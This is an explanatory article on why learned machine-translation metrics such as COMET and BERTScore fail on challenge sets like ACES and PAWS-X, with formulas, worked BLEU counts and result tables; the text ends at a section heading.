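# Why learned evaluation metrics fail on adversarial challenge sets: lexical overlap, copied source text and wrong-language outputs

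## How learned metrics score text and how challenge sets test them

An evaluation metric for machine translation is a program that scores translations for quality. Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, developers use these scores to compare two versions of a system, choose which one to release and report progress in papers. The standard metrics long counted the words that a translation shared with a human translation of the same text. Around 2019, neural language models, most of them fine-tuned on human quality ratings, began to replace word counting. Their scores match human ratings more closely, and researchers still depend on these learned metrics. For example, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, switches from the word-counting metric BLEU to the learned metric COMET as its main measure in its later chapters.

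Learned metrics perform well on average, but they also make some odd errors. Some score a wrong translation above a correct one because the wrong one reuses words from the human translation. Others give the higher score to a sentence left untranslated, or to a fluent translation into the wrong language. Researchers exposed many of these failures with challenge sets, which are collections of test items that each probe one kind of error.

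### One sentence and its translations

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) presents a large challenge set for translation metrics. In one item, the source, or text to translate, is the German sentence "Ich hasste jedes Stück der Schule!" The reference, a translation that serves as the standard of comparison, is "I hated every bit of school!" The item has two candidates, which are the translations to be scored. "I loathed every bit of school!" is correct, while "I loved every bit of school!" reverses the meaning.

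Metrics differ in which of these texts they take as input. A reference-based metric takes the candidate and the reference. A hybrid metric is a reference-based metric that also takes the source. A reference-free metric takes only the source and the candidate. Researchers also call this task quality estimation.

### From counting words to predicting ratings

The oldest family, string metrics, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. BLEU, from 2002, works with words. For each n from 1 to 4 it computes $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean:

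$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min(1, \; e^{\,1 - r/c})$$

Here $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and reference. The brevity penalty, BP, stops a system from earning a high score with a few safe words. BLEU usually pools its counts over a whole test set, but the arithmetic is easier to follow on one sentence. Leaving punctuation aside, "I loathed every bit of school" shares five of its six words with the reference, three of its five word pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three quadruples. The product of these fractions is 1/12, and the score is about 0.54. "I loved every bit of school" gets the same counts and the same score, because BLEU does not distinguish a replacement word that is a synonym from one that is an opposite.

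The metric chrF does the same kind of counting with characters. It averages precision $P$ (the share of the candidate's character n-grams found in the reference) and recall $R$ (the share of the reference's n-grams found in the candidate) over lengths of one to six characters, and combines them:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\, P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The usual setting is $\beta = 2$, which favours recall. On the school example, chrF gives "loathed" about 0.81 and "loved" about 0.80. The order is right only because "loathed" happens to share a few more letters with "hated".

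Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with similarity between embeddings, the vectors by which a neural model represents words. The embeddings are contextual, so a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. Let $c_1, \dots, c_m$ be the vectors of the candidate's tokens (words or pieces of words) and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ those of the reference. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, $s_{ij} = c_i \cdot r_j / (\lVert c_i \rVert \lVert r_j \rVert)$. Each token then pairs up with its most similar counterpart in the other sentence:

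$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Comparing word vectors improves on counting matching words because a synonym can earn credit. But language models learn these vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and "loved" and "hated" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors can be similar too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "hated" has a similarity of 0.9 with "loathed" and 0.8 with "loved", and that the other five words match perfectly. The correct translation, which uses "loathed", then scores less than 0.02 higher than the wrong one, because the 0.1 difference is averaged over six words.

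BERTScore involves no training on human judgements. COMET does, and it became the model for a whole family of later metrics. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, started from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that had learned from text in many languages by filling in hidden words. The metric passes source, candidate and reference through this encoder separately. It mixes the encoder's layers into one vector per token, with learned weights for the layers, and averages the token vectors into one vector per sentence: $s$ for the source, $h$ for the candidate and $r$ for the reference. It then joins six pieces into one long vector:

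$$x = (h, \; r, \; h \odot s, \; h \odot r, \; |h - s|, \; |h - r|)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, and the bars mean the absolute difference, again element by element. A small feed-forward network $f$ turns $x$ into a single number. Training adjusts the network and the encoder together so that this number comes close to the human rating $y$, by minimising the mean squared error over $N$ rated translations:

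$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( f(x_i) - y_i \right)^2$$

The source vector $s$ enters $x$ only in comparison with the candidate. Rei and colleagues tried adding it on its own, but agreement with humans rose in just 8 of 18 language pairs, by 0.0009 on average. They left it out, on the intuition that the most important information comes from the reference. A reference-free version of the metric, COMET-QE, uses only the source and candidate.

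The network learns whatever features of $x$ correlated with high ratings in its training data, and nothing in this procedure checks whether a translation is correct. If translations close to the reference mostly earned high ratings, closeness to the reference predicts ratings well, and training does not require the network to learn anything else.

Rei and colleagues also built a variant that learns from comparisons instead of scores. Each training item contains a better candidate $h^+$ and a worse one $h^-$, and training pushes the worse one away from both the source and the reference until it is farther from them than the better one by a fixed margin $\epsilon$. The loss for the source is $\max\{0, \; d(s, h^+) - d(s, h^-) + \epsilon\}$, where $d$ is the distance between two vectors, and the reference adds a term of the same form. The final score depends only on how close the candidate is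 to the source and the reference.

### What the human ratings cover

Two kinds of rating supply most of the training data. In direct assessment (DA), annotators rate each translation on a continuous scale, usually from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error with its type and severity, and a formula converts the marks into a score. The formula that Rei and colleagues used subtracts a penalty from 100. The penalty counts a minor error as 1, a major error as 5 and a critical error as 10, and it shrinks as sentence length increases. DA is cheaper to collect but doesn't identify individual errors. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), from the company that developed COMET, describes the same architecture trained on DA, on MQM and on a third measure, which counts the edits a person makes to correct a translation.

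Agreement between a metric and human raters needs a measure of its own. A common one starts from contrastive pairs, that is, a better and a worse translation of one source. The metric passes if it gives the better one the higher score. With $C$ pairs ranked correctly and $D$ pairs ranked wrongly, the tau-like score (after Kendall's tau, a statistic for comparing rankings) is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

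Tau runs from −1 to 1, and a tie counts as wrong. Because every pair falls into $C$ or $D$, the share of pairs ranked correctly is $(\tau + 1)/2$. A tau of 0.05 therefore means 52.5%, barely better than chance, and a tau of −0.5 means 25%.

Rei and colleagues reported this score on translations from the 2019 round of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for metrics. From English into German, BLEU scored 0.248, chrF 0.321, BERTScore 0.363 and the comparison-trained COMET 0.427, which means they ranked 62%, 66%, 68% and 71% of pairs correctly. Learned metrics were clearly ahead, but the best still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, even though the WMT organisers had excluded close calls by dropping all pairs whose ratings lay within 25 points of each other.

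The comparison-trained COMET learned from WMT ratings of 2017 and 2018 and was tested on ratings of 2019. Both sets contain ordinary output from systems that research groups thought good enough to enter. Such systems rarely return a sentence untranslated or answer in Catalan when asked for Spanish, so a reader would not notice a metric's failures on these errors in its average score. If 20 pairs in a test of 10,000 contain a copied source sentence, the accuracy of a metric that gets all 20 wrong is only 0.2 percentage points lower than that of one that gets them all right, a difference of 0.004 in tau. The gap between BERTScore and COMET in the figures above is sixteen times as large.

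The mean squared error used in training is also an average, so a kind of input that makes up one example in five hundred has little effect on it. A network can reach a low error without learning how to score such inputs.

Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, add that researchers mostly test a metric by checking whether it can tell which of two systems is better over a large test set, where mistakes on single sentences can cancel out. Metrics tested successfully on strong systems may also later be used to score weak ones, which produce odd sentences more often.

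### The ACES challenge set

Challenge sets consist of cases that are rare in ordinary test data. Margaret King and Kirsten Falkedal proposed test suites for translation systems as early as 1990, but researchers applied the idea to metrics much later. WMT added contrastive challenge sets to its metrics competition in 2021. ACES followed in 2022 with 36,476 contrastive pairs in 146 language pairs (German to English and English to German count separately). It covers 68 phenomena, from missing commas to errors that can't be detected without common sense.

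Each item has four texts: a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. Amrhein and colleagues took most of the material from existing collections, mainly FLORES (Wikipedia sentences with professional translations into about a hundred languages), PAWS-X (sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but sometimes differ in meaning) and XNLI (sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither). They avoided data from the WMT competitions because metrics are trained on it.

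The simplest way to make a pair is to damage a correct translation. For date errors, a script finds a translation that mentions a month. It abbreviates the month in the correct version, for example from "November" to "Nov.", and replaces it with a different month, such as "August", in the incorrect one. Neither version matches the reference word for word, so a metric can't identify the correct one by exact matching.

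To create omission errors, Amrhein and colleagues used a program to remove a phrase from the source, then translated both the full and shortened versions with a translation model. They kept only cases where deleting words from the full translation yields the short one. They then paired the short translation with the full source, so that the translation omits something. For additions, they paired the full translation with a source and reference from which the phrase had been removed. EdinburghNLP's *Dataset Card for ACES and Span-ACES* gives an example in which the English source mentions only athletes, but the incorrect Spanish translation mentions young athletes.

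Some items deliberately use a reference that is too ambiguous to separate the correct translation from the incorrect one. For example, in a German source sentence, the manager fired "die Bäckerin", a female baker. The English reference has only "the baker", and the candidates have "the female baker" and "the male baker". Both candidates are equally close to the reference, so only a metric that uses the source can choose between them.

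A smaller group of ACES items comes from real system output in a few language directions, with errors identified and corrected by hand. In many items the better translation is still imperfect, which is closer to the translations that metrics score in practice. ACES also keeps easy items and was not filtered by how existing metrics performed, so a low score does not result from selecting items that metrics had already failed.

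The phenomena fall into ten categories, nine for accuracy and one for punctuation. The table's last column gives each category's weight in a summary score.

| Category | Pairs | What is wrong with the incorrect translation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 999 | Content that the source lacks | 5 |
| Omission | 999 | A phrase of the source is missing | 5 |
| Mistranslation | 24,457 | Wrong name, number, date, pronoun, word sense or word order, among others | 5 |
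| Overtranslation | 1,000 | A word is too specific: "BMW" for "car" | 5 |
| Undertranslation | 1,000 | A word is too general: "vehicle" for "car" | 5 |
| Untranslated | 1,300 | Single words or the whole sentence remain in the source language | 1 |
| Do not translate | 100 | A song title or the like appears in translation when it should stay as it is | 1 |
| Real-world knowledge | 2,948 | "Loved" for "hated", or a statement against common sense | 1 |
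| Wrong language | 2,000 | A translation into a related language, such as Catalan for Spanish | 1 |
| Punctuation | 1,673 | Missing or altered punctuation marks | 0.1 |

Mistranslation makes up two thirds of the set. To keep it from dominating the results, Amrhein and colleagues computed the tau-like score for each phenomenon and averaged the scores within each category, so that a phenomenon with 100 pairs counts as much as one with 1,000. These averages can hide differences within a category. "Untranslated", for example, includes both sentences with one foreign word and sentences copied whole, and a metric may handle one of these well and the other badly.

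### The ACES-Score and its weights

The summary score, which the authors call the ACES-Score, multiplies the tau of each category by its weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{ACES-Score} = \sum_k w_k \, \tau_k$$

The weights add up to 29.1, so the score runs from −29.1 to 29.1. They follow a convention from MQM annotation, in which a major error counts as 5, a minor error as 1 and a punctuation error as 0.1.

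A sentence left entirely in the source language ranks as a minor error, even though a reader who does not know that language gets nothing out of it. Amrhein and colleagues ranked it this way because a language detection tool can catch untranslated and wrong-language output automatically, and a human editor will spot it at once. Both can miss a wrong date in a fluent sentence. Real-world knowledge gets a weight of 1 because they did not expect metrics of the time to capture it. The weights therefore depend partly on how bad an error is and partly on what a metric can reasonably be expected to detect.

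This is defensible as long as somebody runs the language detector. It also means that the ACES-Score gives little weight to two of the strangest failures of learned metrics, those on copied source text and wrong-language output. A metric that ranks every wrong-language pair incorrectly scores only 2 points below a perfect one on a scale that spans 58.2 points, whereas doing the same on mistranslation would lower its score by 10. KG-BERTScore, the top metric of 2022, had a total of 17.28 and a tau of −0.456 on untranslated text, which means it ranked 27% of those pairs correctly.

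Moghe and colleagues, who extended the study to 47 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 competitions, warn against judging a metric by the ACES-Score alone. They note that chrF does well in six of the ten categories but has a poor total score. They also expect developers could game the score by working on the heavily weighted categories. The score is best suited to quickly checking whether a new version of a metric has changed, before looking more closely at the separate categories.

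### Limits of contrastive tests

A contrastive pair tests the order of two scores and ignores the distance between them. A metric passes with 0.801 against 0.800 just as it does with 0.9 against 0.2. For somebody who wants to discard every translation below a threshold, the first result is close to worthless. Moghe and colleagues therefore added a second measure. They put the metrics on a common scale, subtracting from each score the metric's average on WMT data and dividing by the spread of its middle half of scores there, and then took the average difference between good and incorrect translations:

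$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average}(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}})$$

Tau and sensitivity can rank error types differently. Among the mistranslations, discourse errors such as wrong pronouns were the easiest group by tau and the hardest by sensitivity. Metrics mostly ranked these pairs correctly, but by small margins.

Ties count as errors, so a metric that gives every translation the same score gets −1, the same as one that ranks every pair backwards. This penalizes metrics that produce few distinct scores. GEMBA-DA, a large language model prompted to grade translations from 0 to 100, used only seven different scores for the entire set, and Moghe and colleagues attribute its poor results partly to the resulting ties. Chance level is also below zero in practice, with a random-score baseline getting between −0.07 and −0.25, depending on the category.

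Another limit of ACES is that most of its errors are planted, so it measures how a metric behaves when an error is present but does not measure how often that error occurs in ordinary use. Estimating the practical damage requires both numbers. The planted errors do have a basis in real output, though. Amrhein and colleagues added the copied sentences after seeing a weak Swahili–English system return its input, and they describe output in a similar language as a common error of multilingual systems.

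ACES covers languages unevenly. English is the source or the target in 84% of the pairs, and translation between English and German or French has the most examples because the dataset's creators could write and check those themselves. All punctuation examples are translations from English to German, and the wrong-language category covers only six language combinations. Much of the text comes from Wikipedia. The set includes only languages that XLM-RoBERTa supports, so it cannot test how metrics handle languages missing from the training data of that encoder, which many of them use. Moghe and colleagues also worry that large language models used as graders may have been trained on the sentences in ACES, because it reuses public datasets.

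Other challenge sets fill some of these gaps. DEMETR, also from 2022, has 31,000 examples of translation from ten languages into English. It covers fewer languages than ACES, but human annotators verified every example. As with ACES, metrics' performance varied widely across error types, and often no metric was clearly best. A set from the German research centre DFKI covers fewer languages than ACES but in more depth, testing over 100 linguistic phenomena with 19,347 examples of translation between German and English.

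## Wrong translations that reuse the reference's words

In the school example, the wrong translation contains one word that the reference lacks, but some wrong translations use only the reference's words. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same six words to describe opposite journeys. Researchers use the term "adversarial paraphrase" for a sentence that has nearly the same words as another but a different meaning. A metric that rewards closeness to the reference may penalize such a translation very little.

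### Word swapping and back-translation

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) used the flight example to explain what was missing from datasets for paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The datasets lacked pairs that share most of their words without being paraphrases, so a model could do well on them by counting the words two sentences share.

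PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) fills the gap with 108,463 pairs based on Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. *ParaFusion* (2024), which introduces a later paraphrase dataset, describes the two steps used to create the pairs. The first step swaps words within a sentence, using a language model to keep the result natural. This often changes the meaning, as in the flights example. The second step is back-translation, in which a system translates a sentence into another language and back. This tends to preserve the meaning and most of the words but can change their order. Human raters then judged whether the sentences were fluent and whether the pairs were paraphrases.

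The dataset needs reordered pairs that keep the same meaning as well as pairs that don't. If every reordering changed the meaning, a model could learn to label any pair with the same words in a different order "not a paraphrase", again without using the meaning of either sentence.

The best models of the time, trained on the existing datasets, scored below 40% accuracy on PAWS. A model that treats shared words as proof of shared meaning would score about the same, because it would be right only on the pairs that are paraphrases. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to 85% without hurting performance on the older tasks. Models that cannot relate distant words in a sentence failed even with this training.

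PAWS-X, also from 2019, extends the Wikipedia part of PAWS to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Professional translators produced the 23,659 sentences in its development and test sets, while the training set was machine-translated.

### From paraphrase pairs to translation tests

A paraphrase pair has two sentences, but an ACES item has four: a source, a reference, a correct translation and an incorrect one. Amrhein and colleagues therefore had to add a source and a correct translation to each pair. They used only adversarial pairs from the PAWS-X development set. The first sentence of a pair became the reference, and the second, which has a different meaning, became the incorrect translation. The source was the first sentence in one of the other six languages. For the correct translation, they machine-translated the first sentence, for example from French into English,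 and corrected the output by hand.

They made 100 correct translations each in English, French and Japanese. Each translation can be paired with six source languages, which gives up to 1,800 combinations, but ACES keeps at most 1,000 examples of any phenomenon. For a metric that does not use the source, the six versions of an item are identical, so it is tested on at most 300 different sets of sentences. At that size, chance alone can easily move one metric's tau by about 0.06.

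In one item, the French source describes a speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM) in Toronto in 1924, Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936. The reference begins "In 1924 he was an invited spokesman for the ICM in Toronto" and continues "in Oslo in 1932 and in 1936 in Zurich". The incorrect translation keeps this vocabulary but swaps the last two cities, ending "in Zurich in 1932 and in Oslo in 1936". The correct translation is much more freely worded. It uses "a guest speaker" and lists the three years before the three cities, in matching order.

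The congress met in Zurich in 1932 and in Oslo in 1936, so the swapped sentence is historically accurate and wrong only as a translation, although Amrhein and colleagues describe it as factually incorrect. A metric based on a language model that has learned the history of mathematics could prefer this sentence because it is true, regardless of the words it shares with the reference.

### Counting the words

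The wrong translation uses the same 21 words as the reference, including all six uses of "in". The correct translation has 18 words, of which 12 match: "he", "for", "ICM", two uses of "in", one "and", the three years and the three cities. Its second "and" doesn't count as a match because the reference has only one. Unigram precision, the $p_1$ of the BLEU formula, is therefore 21/21 = 1 for the wrong translation and 12/18 ≈ 0.67 for the correct one.

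Comparing longer runs of words partly reveals the changed order. The wrong translation has 20 word pairs, and only two of them, "1924 in" and "Zurich in", are missing from the reference, so its bigram precision is 18/20 = 0.90. The correct translation matches on just 5 of its 17 pairs, or 0.29. The table extends the count to runs of up to four words, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Length of run | Wrong translation | Correct translation |
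|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 21 of 21 | 12 of 18 |
| 2 words | 18 of 20 | 5 of 17 |
| 3 words | 12 of 19 | 0 of 16 |
| 4 words | 9 of 18 | 0 of 15 |

The BLEU score is 0.73 for the wrong translation and 0 for the correct one. The wrong translation loses some matches because of the swap, but the correct one loses far more because it uses different words.

Learned metrics compare vectors instead of words, but they can lose word order too. Suppose a word's vector did not depend on its context. BERTScore would then match every word of the wrong translation to an identical vector in the reference, regardless of position, and the score would be a perfect 1. COMET averages the word vectors of each sentence, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. The vector $h$ for the wrong translation would therefore equal the vector $r$ for the reference, and $|h - r|$ would be zero. The network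 would receive the same input as it does for an exact copy of the reference, so it would give the same score.

In reality, the encoder adjusts each vector to its position and neighbours, so "Oslo" near "1932" differs somewhat from "Oslo" near "1936". Such a metric can distinguish the two sentences only by these adjustments. They are small because most of the neighbours are the same in both sentences, and averaging over 21 words further reduces their effect on the score.

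ACES has a second group of items, taken from XNLI, in which the wrong translation reuses words from the reference. In one, the reference is "Real noise appeals to the old". The correct translation says that real noise "attracts the elderly", while the incorrect one says that it appeals to the young and appalls the old. The incorrect translation contains all six words of the reference, and the correct one contains only three. Amrhein and colleagues kept only sentence pairs with a chrF score of at least 0.5 for this group, so the two sentences in each pair share a lot of text.

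### What the metrics scored

Amrhein and colleagues compared the average tau of learned reference-based metrics with that of reference-free metrics on the PAWS-X items, first for metrics from the 2022 competition and then for those from 2023. Moghe and colleagues later pooled both years. The figures after the ± sign show how much individual metrics differ from the average, and the percentages are the share of pairs ranked correctly.

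| Metrics from | Reference-based | Reference-free |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.05 ± 0.12 (52.5%) | 0.23 ± 0.15 (61.5%) |
| 2023 | 0.05 ± 0.16 (52.5%) | 0.27 ± 0.16 (63.5%) |
| Both years | 0.05 ± 0.17 (52.5%) | 0.24 ± 0.17 (62%) |

Metrics that use a correct human translation do worse here than metrics that don't. On average they do barely better than chance, and a year of development did not change this. Even BLEU had a clearly higher tau on the ordinary translations of the 2019 competition than these metrics have here.

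The learned metrics' results near 50% seem to come from two opposing influences, meaning and shared wording, that roughly cancel out, rather than from guessing. A metric that always gave the higher score to the candidate with more of the reference's words would get nearly every pair wrong and score close to −1. The learned metrics score well above that, so they must detect the change of meaning in many cases.

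Even the reference-free metrics score the wrong translation at least as high as the correct one in more than a third of the pairs. The two groups also overlap. A reference-based metric one step (0.16) above its group's 2023 average reaches 0.21, which is higher than the 0.11 of a reference-free metric one step below its group's average.

### Which words occur together

Amrhein and colleagues had expected metrics to do poorly on this test. They cite a 2021 study by Sinha and colleagues on an English model trained to fill in masked words. The study argues that such models succeed at other tasks because they learn which words tend to occur together, rather than sentence structure. Amrhein and colleagues expected the same of multilingual models and the metrics built on them.

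The training task makes this plausible. When training hides the word "Oslo" in the reference, the model has to predict it from the remaining words. The other cities, the years and the name of the congress all suggest that the missing word is a city, but nothing in the sentence indicates which city belongs to which year. A model that represents this link will therefore rarely predict the word better than one that does not, so training does little to strengthen the representation.

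But if the encoders recorded only which words occur together, a reference-free metric should score about 50%, because the French source names three cities and three years, and both English candidates contain all six. A reference-based metric should do much worse, because the wrong translation matches the reference word for word. Both groups do better than these predictions, so the encoders must retain some information about order. The explanation also does not account for the gap between the groups, since both use similar encoders. Moghe and colleagues list XLM-RoBERTa and mT5, another multilingual model trained to restore missing text, under metrics of both kinds.

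The gap makes more sense if encoders capture little about word order and reference-based metrics also reward wording shared with the reference. Let $m$ be the advantage that the correct translation gets for its meaning and $b$ the advantage that the wrong one gets for repeating the reference's words. A reference-free metric ranks the pair correctly when $m > 0$, whereas a reference-based metric needs $m > b$. If the swap barely changes the encoder's output, $m$ is small and even a modest $b$ exceeds it.

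The averages alone cannot confirm this account, because the two groups contain different systems with different training. Comparing metrics from the same family, with and without a reference, is more informative. The published scores by metric cover a broader group of mistranslations that includes the PAWS-X items, literally translated idioms, hand-made word swaps and ambiguous references. The metrics in the first three rows below encode each text separately, and those in the last three process the texts together.

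| Family and year of test | Tau with reference | Tau without reference |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-20 and COMET-QE, 2022 | 0.399 | 0.208 |
| MS-COMET-22 and its reference-free version, 2022 | 0.360 | 0.416 |
| XLsim and XLsimQE, 2023 | 0.236 | 0.134 |
| UniTE and UniTE-src, 2022 | 0.424 | 0.551 |
| MetricX-23 and MetricX-23-QE, 2023 | 0.393 | 0.628 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble and its reference-free version, 2023 | 0.626 | 0.651 |

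Omitting the reference helps in four of the six families, including all three that encode the texts together. It hurts COMET-20 and XLsim, which reduce each sentence to a vector before comparing them. One possible reason is that a model that encodes source and candidate together can compare which year appears next to which city in each, whereas averaging each sentence into a vector may lose that information. MS-COMET doesn't fit this pattern, and the metrics also differ in size and training data, so this explanation is tentative. The ambiguous references also put reference-based metrics at a disadvantage unrelated to word order.

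XCOMET offers the cleanest comparison because the same model can work with or without a reference, so its encoder cannot explain any difference between the two settings. It ranked 81% of pairs correctly with the reference and 83% without. Amrhein and colleagues suspect that training one model for both settings teaches it to use the source even when a reference is available. If so, MetricX-23's much larger gap comes from how it learned to use the reference, and a metric can use a reference without losing this much accuracy.

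The hand-made swaps in that broader group could help separate $m$ from $b$. In one, the correct translation recommends coffee in the morning and chamomile tea in the evening, and the incorrect one swaps the two drinks. Both candidates contain the same words, so neither gets a bonus for vocabulary. If reference-based metrics did as well as reference-free ones on such items but not on the PAWS-X items, that bonus would be the likely cause. If both kinds of metric did badly, the cause would more likely be the encoders' weak sensitivity to word order.

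The PAWS experiment also suggests that fine-tuning matters as well as pretraining. The accuracy of paraphrase models rose from below 40% to 85% once their training data included pairs in which shared words were misleading. Such pairs are rare in the rated translations that metrics learn from.

Moghe and colleagues recommend adding paraphrases to the training data and designing loss functions that discourage reliance on shared words. Ordinary paraphrases would train a metric to accept correct translations that use different words, but not to penalise wrong translations that reuse the reference's words. That would also require adversarial paraphrases. PAWS would be an obvious source, but ACES would no longer be a fair test of a metric trained on it, since the test items come from the same collection.

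## Wrong names and numbers, and correct synonyms

The adversarial paraphrases from PAWS-X repeat the reference's words in a different order. A metric can fail on them because it rewards the shared words or because the change of order barely affects its encoder's output. Wrong names and numbers help separate the two causes. If a translation has "Garza" where the source and the reference have "Madonna", a metric can detect the error without using word order.

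The 2021 WMT competition included a simple version of this test, in which the organisers changed a number in a correct translation and compared the result with the unchanged version. Most neural metrics did well on it. Amrhein and colleagues considered it too simple because it covers only a small part of the translations that a metric may have to compare, so they kept it as the first of three levels and added two harder ones.

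### One wrong name at three levels

In their example, the Spanish source is "Sin embargo, Michael Jackson, Prince y Madonna fueron influencias para el álbum." The reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." The table shows the candidates at each level with their BLEU scores, which again ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Level | Correct translation | BLEU | Wrong translation | BLEU |
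|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | 0.72 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Garza were influences on the album. | 0.50 |
| 2 | Same as level 1 | 0.72 | Michael Jackson, Prince and Garza were, however, influences on the album. | 0.70 |
| 3 | The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though. | 0 | Same as level 2 | 0.70 |

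At level 1, the candidates differ only in the name. At level 2, the wrong translation is the reference with one name replaced, and the correct one is worded much like the reference. At level 3, the correct translation is worded very differently from the reference. It shares 6 of its 11 words with the reference, while the wrong one shares 10 of 11.

The error, source and reference are the same at every level, and each step changes only one of the two candidates. Even so, BLEU's margin in favour of the correct translation falls from 0.22 to 0.02 and then to −0.70. If a metric passes at level 1 and fails at level 3, the cause must be the wording around the name.

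To build many such items, Amrhein and colleagues used the paraphrases in PAWS-X as alternative translations. They sorted these paraphrases into similar and dissimilar groups by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A program found people's names, and a software library supplied the replacements. Other items contain a wrong number, or a smaller error such as one changed digit or one missing letter. The items cover 42 language pairs, every combination of the seven PAWS-X languages.

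### How the scores fell

Amrhein and colleagues averaged tau at each level separately for the reference-based metrics of 2022, excluding string metrics such as BLEU, and for the reference-free metrics. The reference-based average fell much more steeply than the reference-free one as the levels got harder. They found the same pattern when they repeated the test with the 2023 metrics.

A reference-free metric does not take the reference as input, so it cannot score a candidate higher for resembling it. Any drop in its score must have another cause, such as fluency. At levels 2 and 3, the wrong translation is well written apart from the name, and its competitor may be clumsier (the level 3 sentence, for example, ends with "though"). Reference-based metrics are exposed to the same difference in fluency, so the reference-free results serve as a rough control. The extra drop among reference-based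 metrics points to overlap with the reference.

Individual metrics differ widely, though. The published scores for each metric cover all the errors that ACES classes as hallucinations, which include wrong dates, wrong units and nonsense words as well as wrong names and numbers at all three levels. In 2022, BERTScore had a tau of −0.06 on this group and COMET-20 had 0.02, so both ranked about 50% of pairs correctly. The best reference-free metric, COMETKiwi, reached 0.49, or about 75%. The best metric overall was a reference-based version of MetricX, with 0.71, or 86%. A later reference-based MetricX came first in 2023 with 0.76, against 0.66 for the best reference-free metric.

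The 2022 versions of MetricX suggest one reason. Its developers trained a smaller and a larger model, each once on direct assessments alone and once on direct assessments mixed with MQM ratings. Adding MQM ratings raised tau from 0.49 to 0.68 for the smaller model and from 0.54 to 0.71 for the larger. An annotator who gives a whole sentence one number may forgive or overlook a wrong name, whereas MQM deducts points for it however good the rest of the sentence is. Training on MQM ratings therefore penalizes a metric more for missing small errors.

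Results on the nonsense words also depend on the target language. These items are built similarly to those in level 3. The wrong translation is the reference with part of one word replaced, so that "mass production" becomes "ins production", and the correct one is a paraphrase. On a small subset of items, BERTScore had a tau of 0.79 for German into English but −0.68 for a group of four language pairs involving Japanese or Korean. COMET-20 fell from 0.71 to −0.32. BERTScore does not train on human ratings, so a lack of ratings for those language pairs cannot explain its result. COMETKiwi, which does not use a reference, scored about the same on both groups (0.51 and 0.47).

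### Claws, talons and crumbs

A companion test uses real errors. Amrhein and colleagues read machine translations of FLORES sentences in four language directions and looked for words the system had invented, translated too literally or left in the source language. They corrected each error by hand, once with the word used in the reference and, where possible, again with a synonym.

One German sentence describes a predator with claws like those of the Velociraptor, and a system translated "Krallen" (claws) as "crumbs". One corrected version uses "claws", as the reference does, and the other uses the synonym "talons". In another example, a system translated the English "dragon flies" into German piece by piece as "Drachenfliegen". The reference uses "Libellen", the usual word, and the synonym is "Wasserjungfern".

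The corrected and faulty sentences differ only in this word, so the rest of the sentence gives neither an advantage. When the correction is "claws", a metric can pass by matching words, because "claws" occurs in the reference and "crumbs" does not. When it is "talons", neither word occurs in the reference, so BLEU would give both sentences the same score, which counts as a failure. To pass, a metric has to treat "talons" as closer in meaning to "claws" than "crumbs" is. The difference between a metric's results with "claws" and with "talons" therefore measures how much it depends on the matching word.

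The table gives the average change in tau, and its spread across metrics, when a synonym replaces the reference's own word.

| Error corrected | Reference-based, 2022 | Reference-based, 2023 | Reference-free, 2022 | Reference-free, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word (hallucination) | −0.22 ± 0.16 | −0.32 ± 0.15 | +0.04 ± 0.07 | +0.06 ± 0.06 |
| Overly literal translation | −0.32 ± 0.16 | −0.22 ± 0.14 | +0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.03 |
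| Untranslated word | −0.44 ± 0.18 | −0.44 ± 0.11 | +0.03 ± 0.24 | −0.03 ± 0.06 |

When tau falls by 0.22, the share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly falls by 11 percentage points, and a fall of 0.44 corresponds to 22 points. The averages for invented words and literal translations swapped order between the two years, so it is unclear which of these errors is more affected.

The quality of the synonyms probably doesn't explain the failures. A careful annotator might mark down "Wasserjungfern", a much rarer word than "Libellen", but if the synonyms were worse translations, reference-free metrics should also do worse with them. On average they do about as well or slightly better. A professional translator chose the reference's word, which could justify scoring "talons" slightly lower than "claws". But a metric fails this test when it scores "talons" no higher than "crumbs", and the translator's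 choice doesn't justify that.

Not every error had a suitable synonym, so the two sets of corrections may not contain exactly the same sentences. This could explain some of the difference in results, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the reference-free metrics worked on the same two sets.

### DEMETR's minimal pairs

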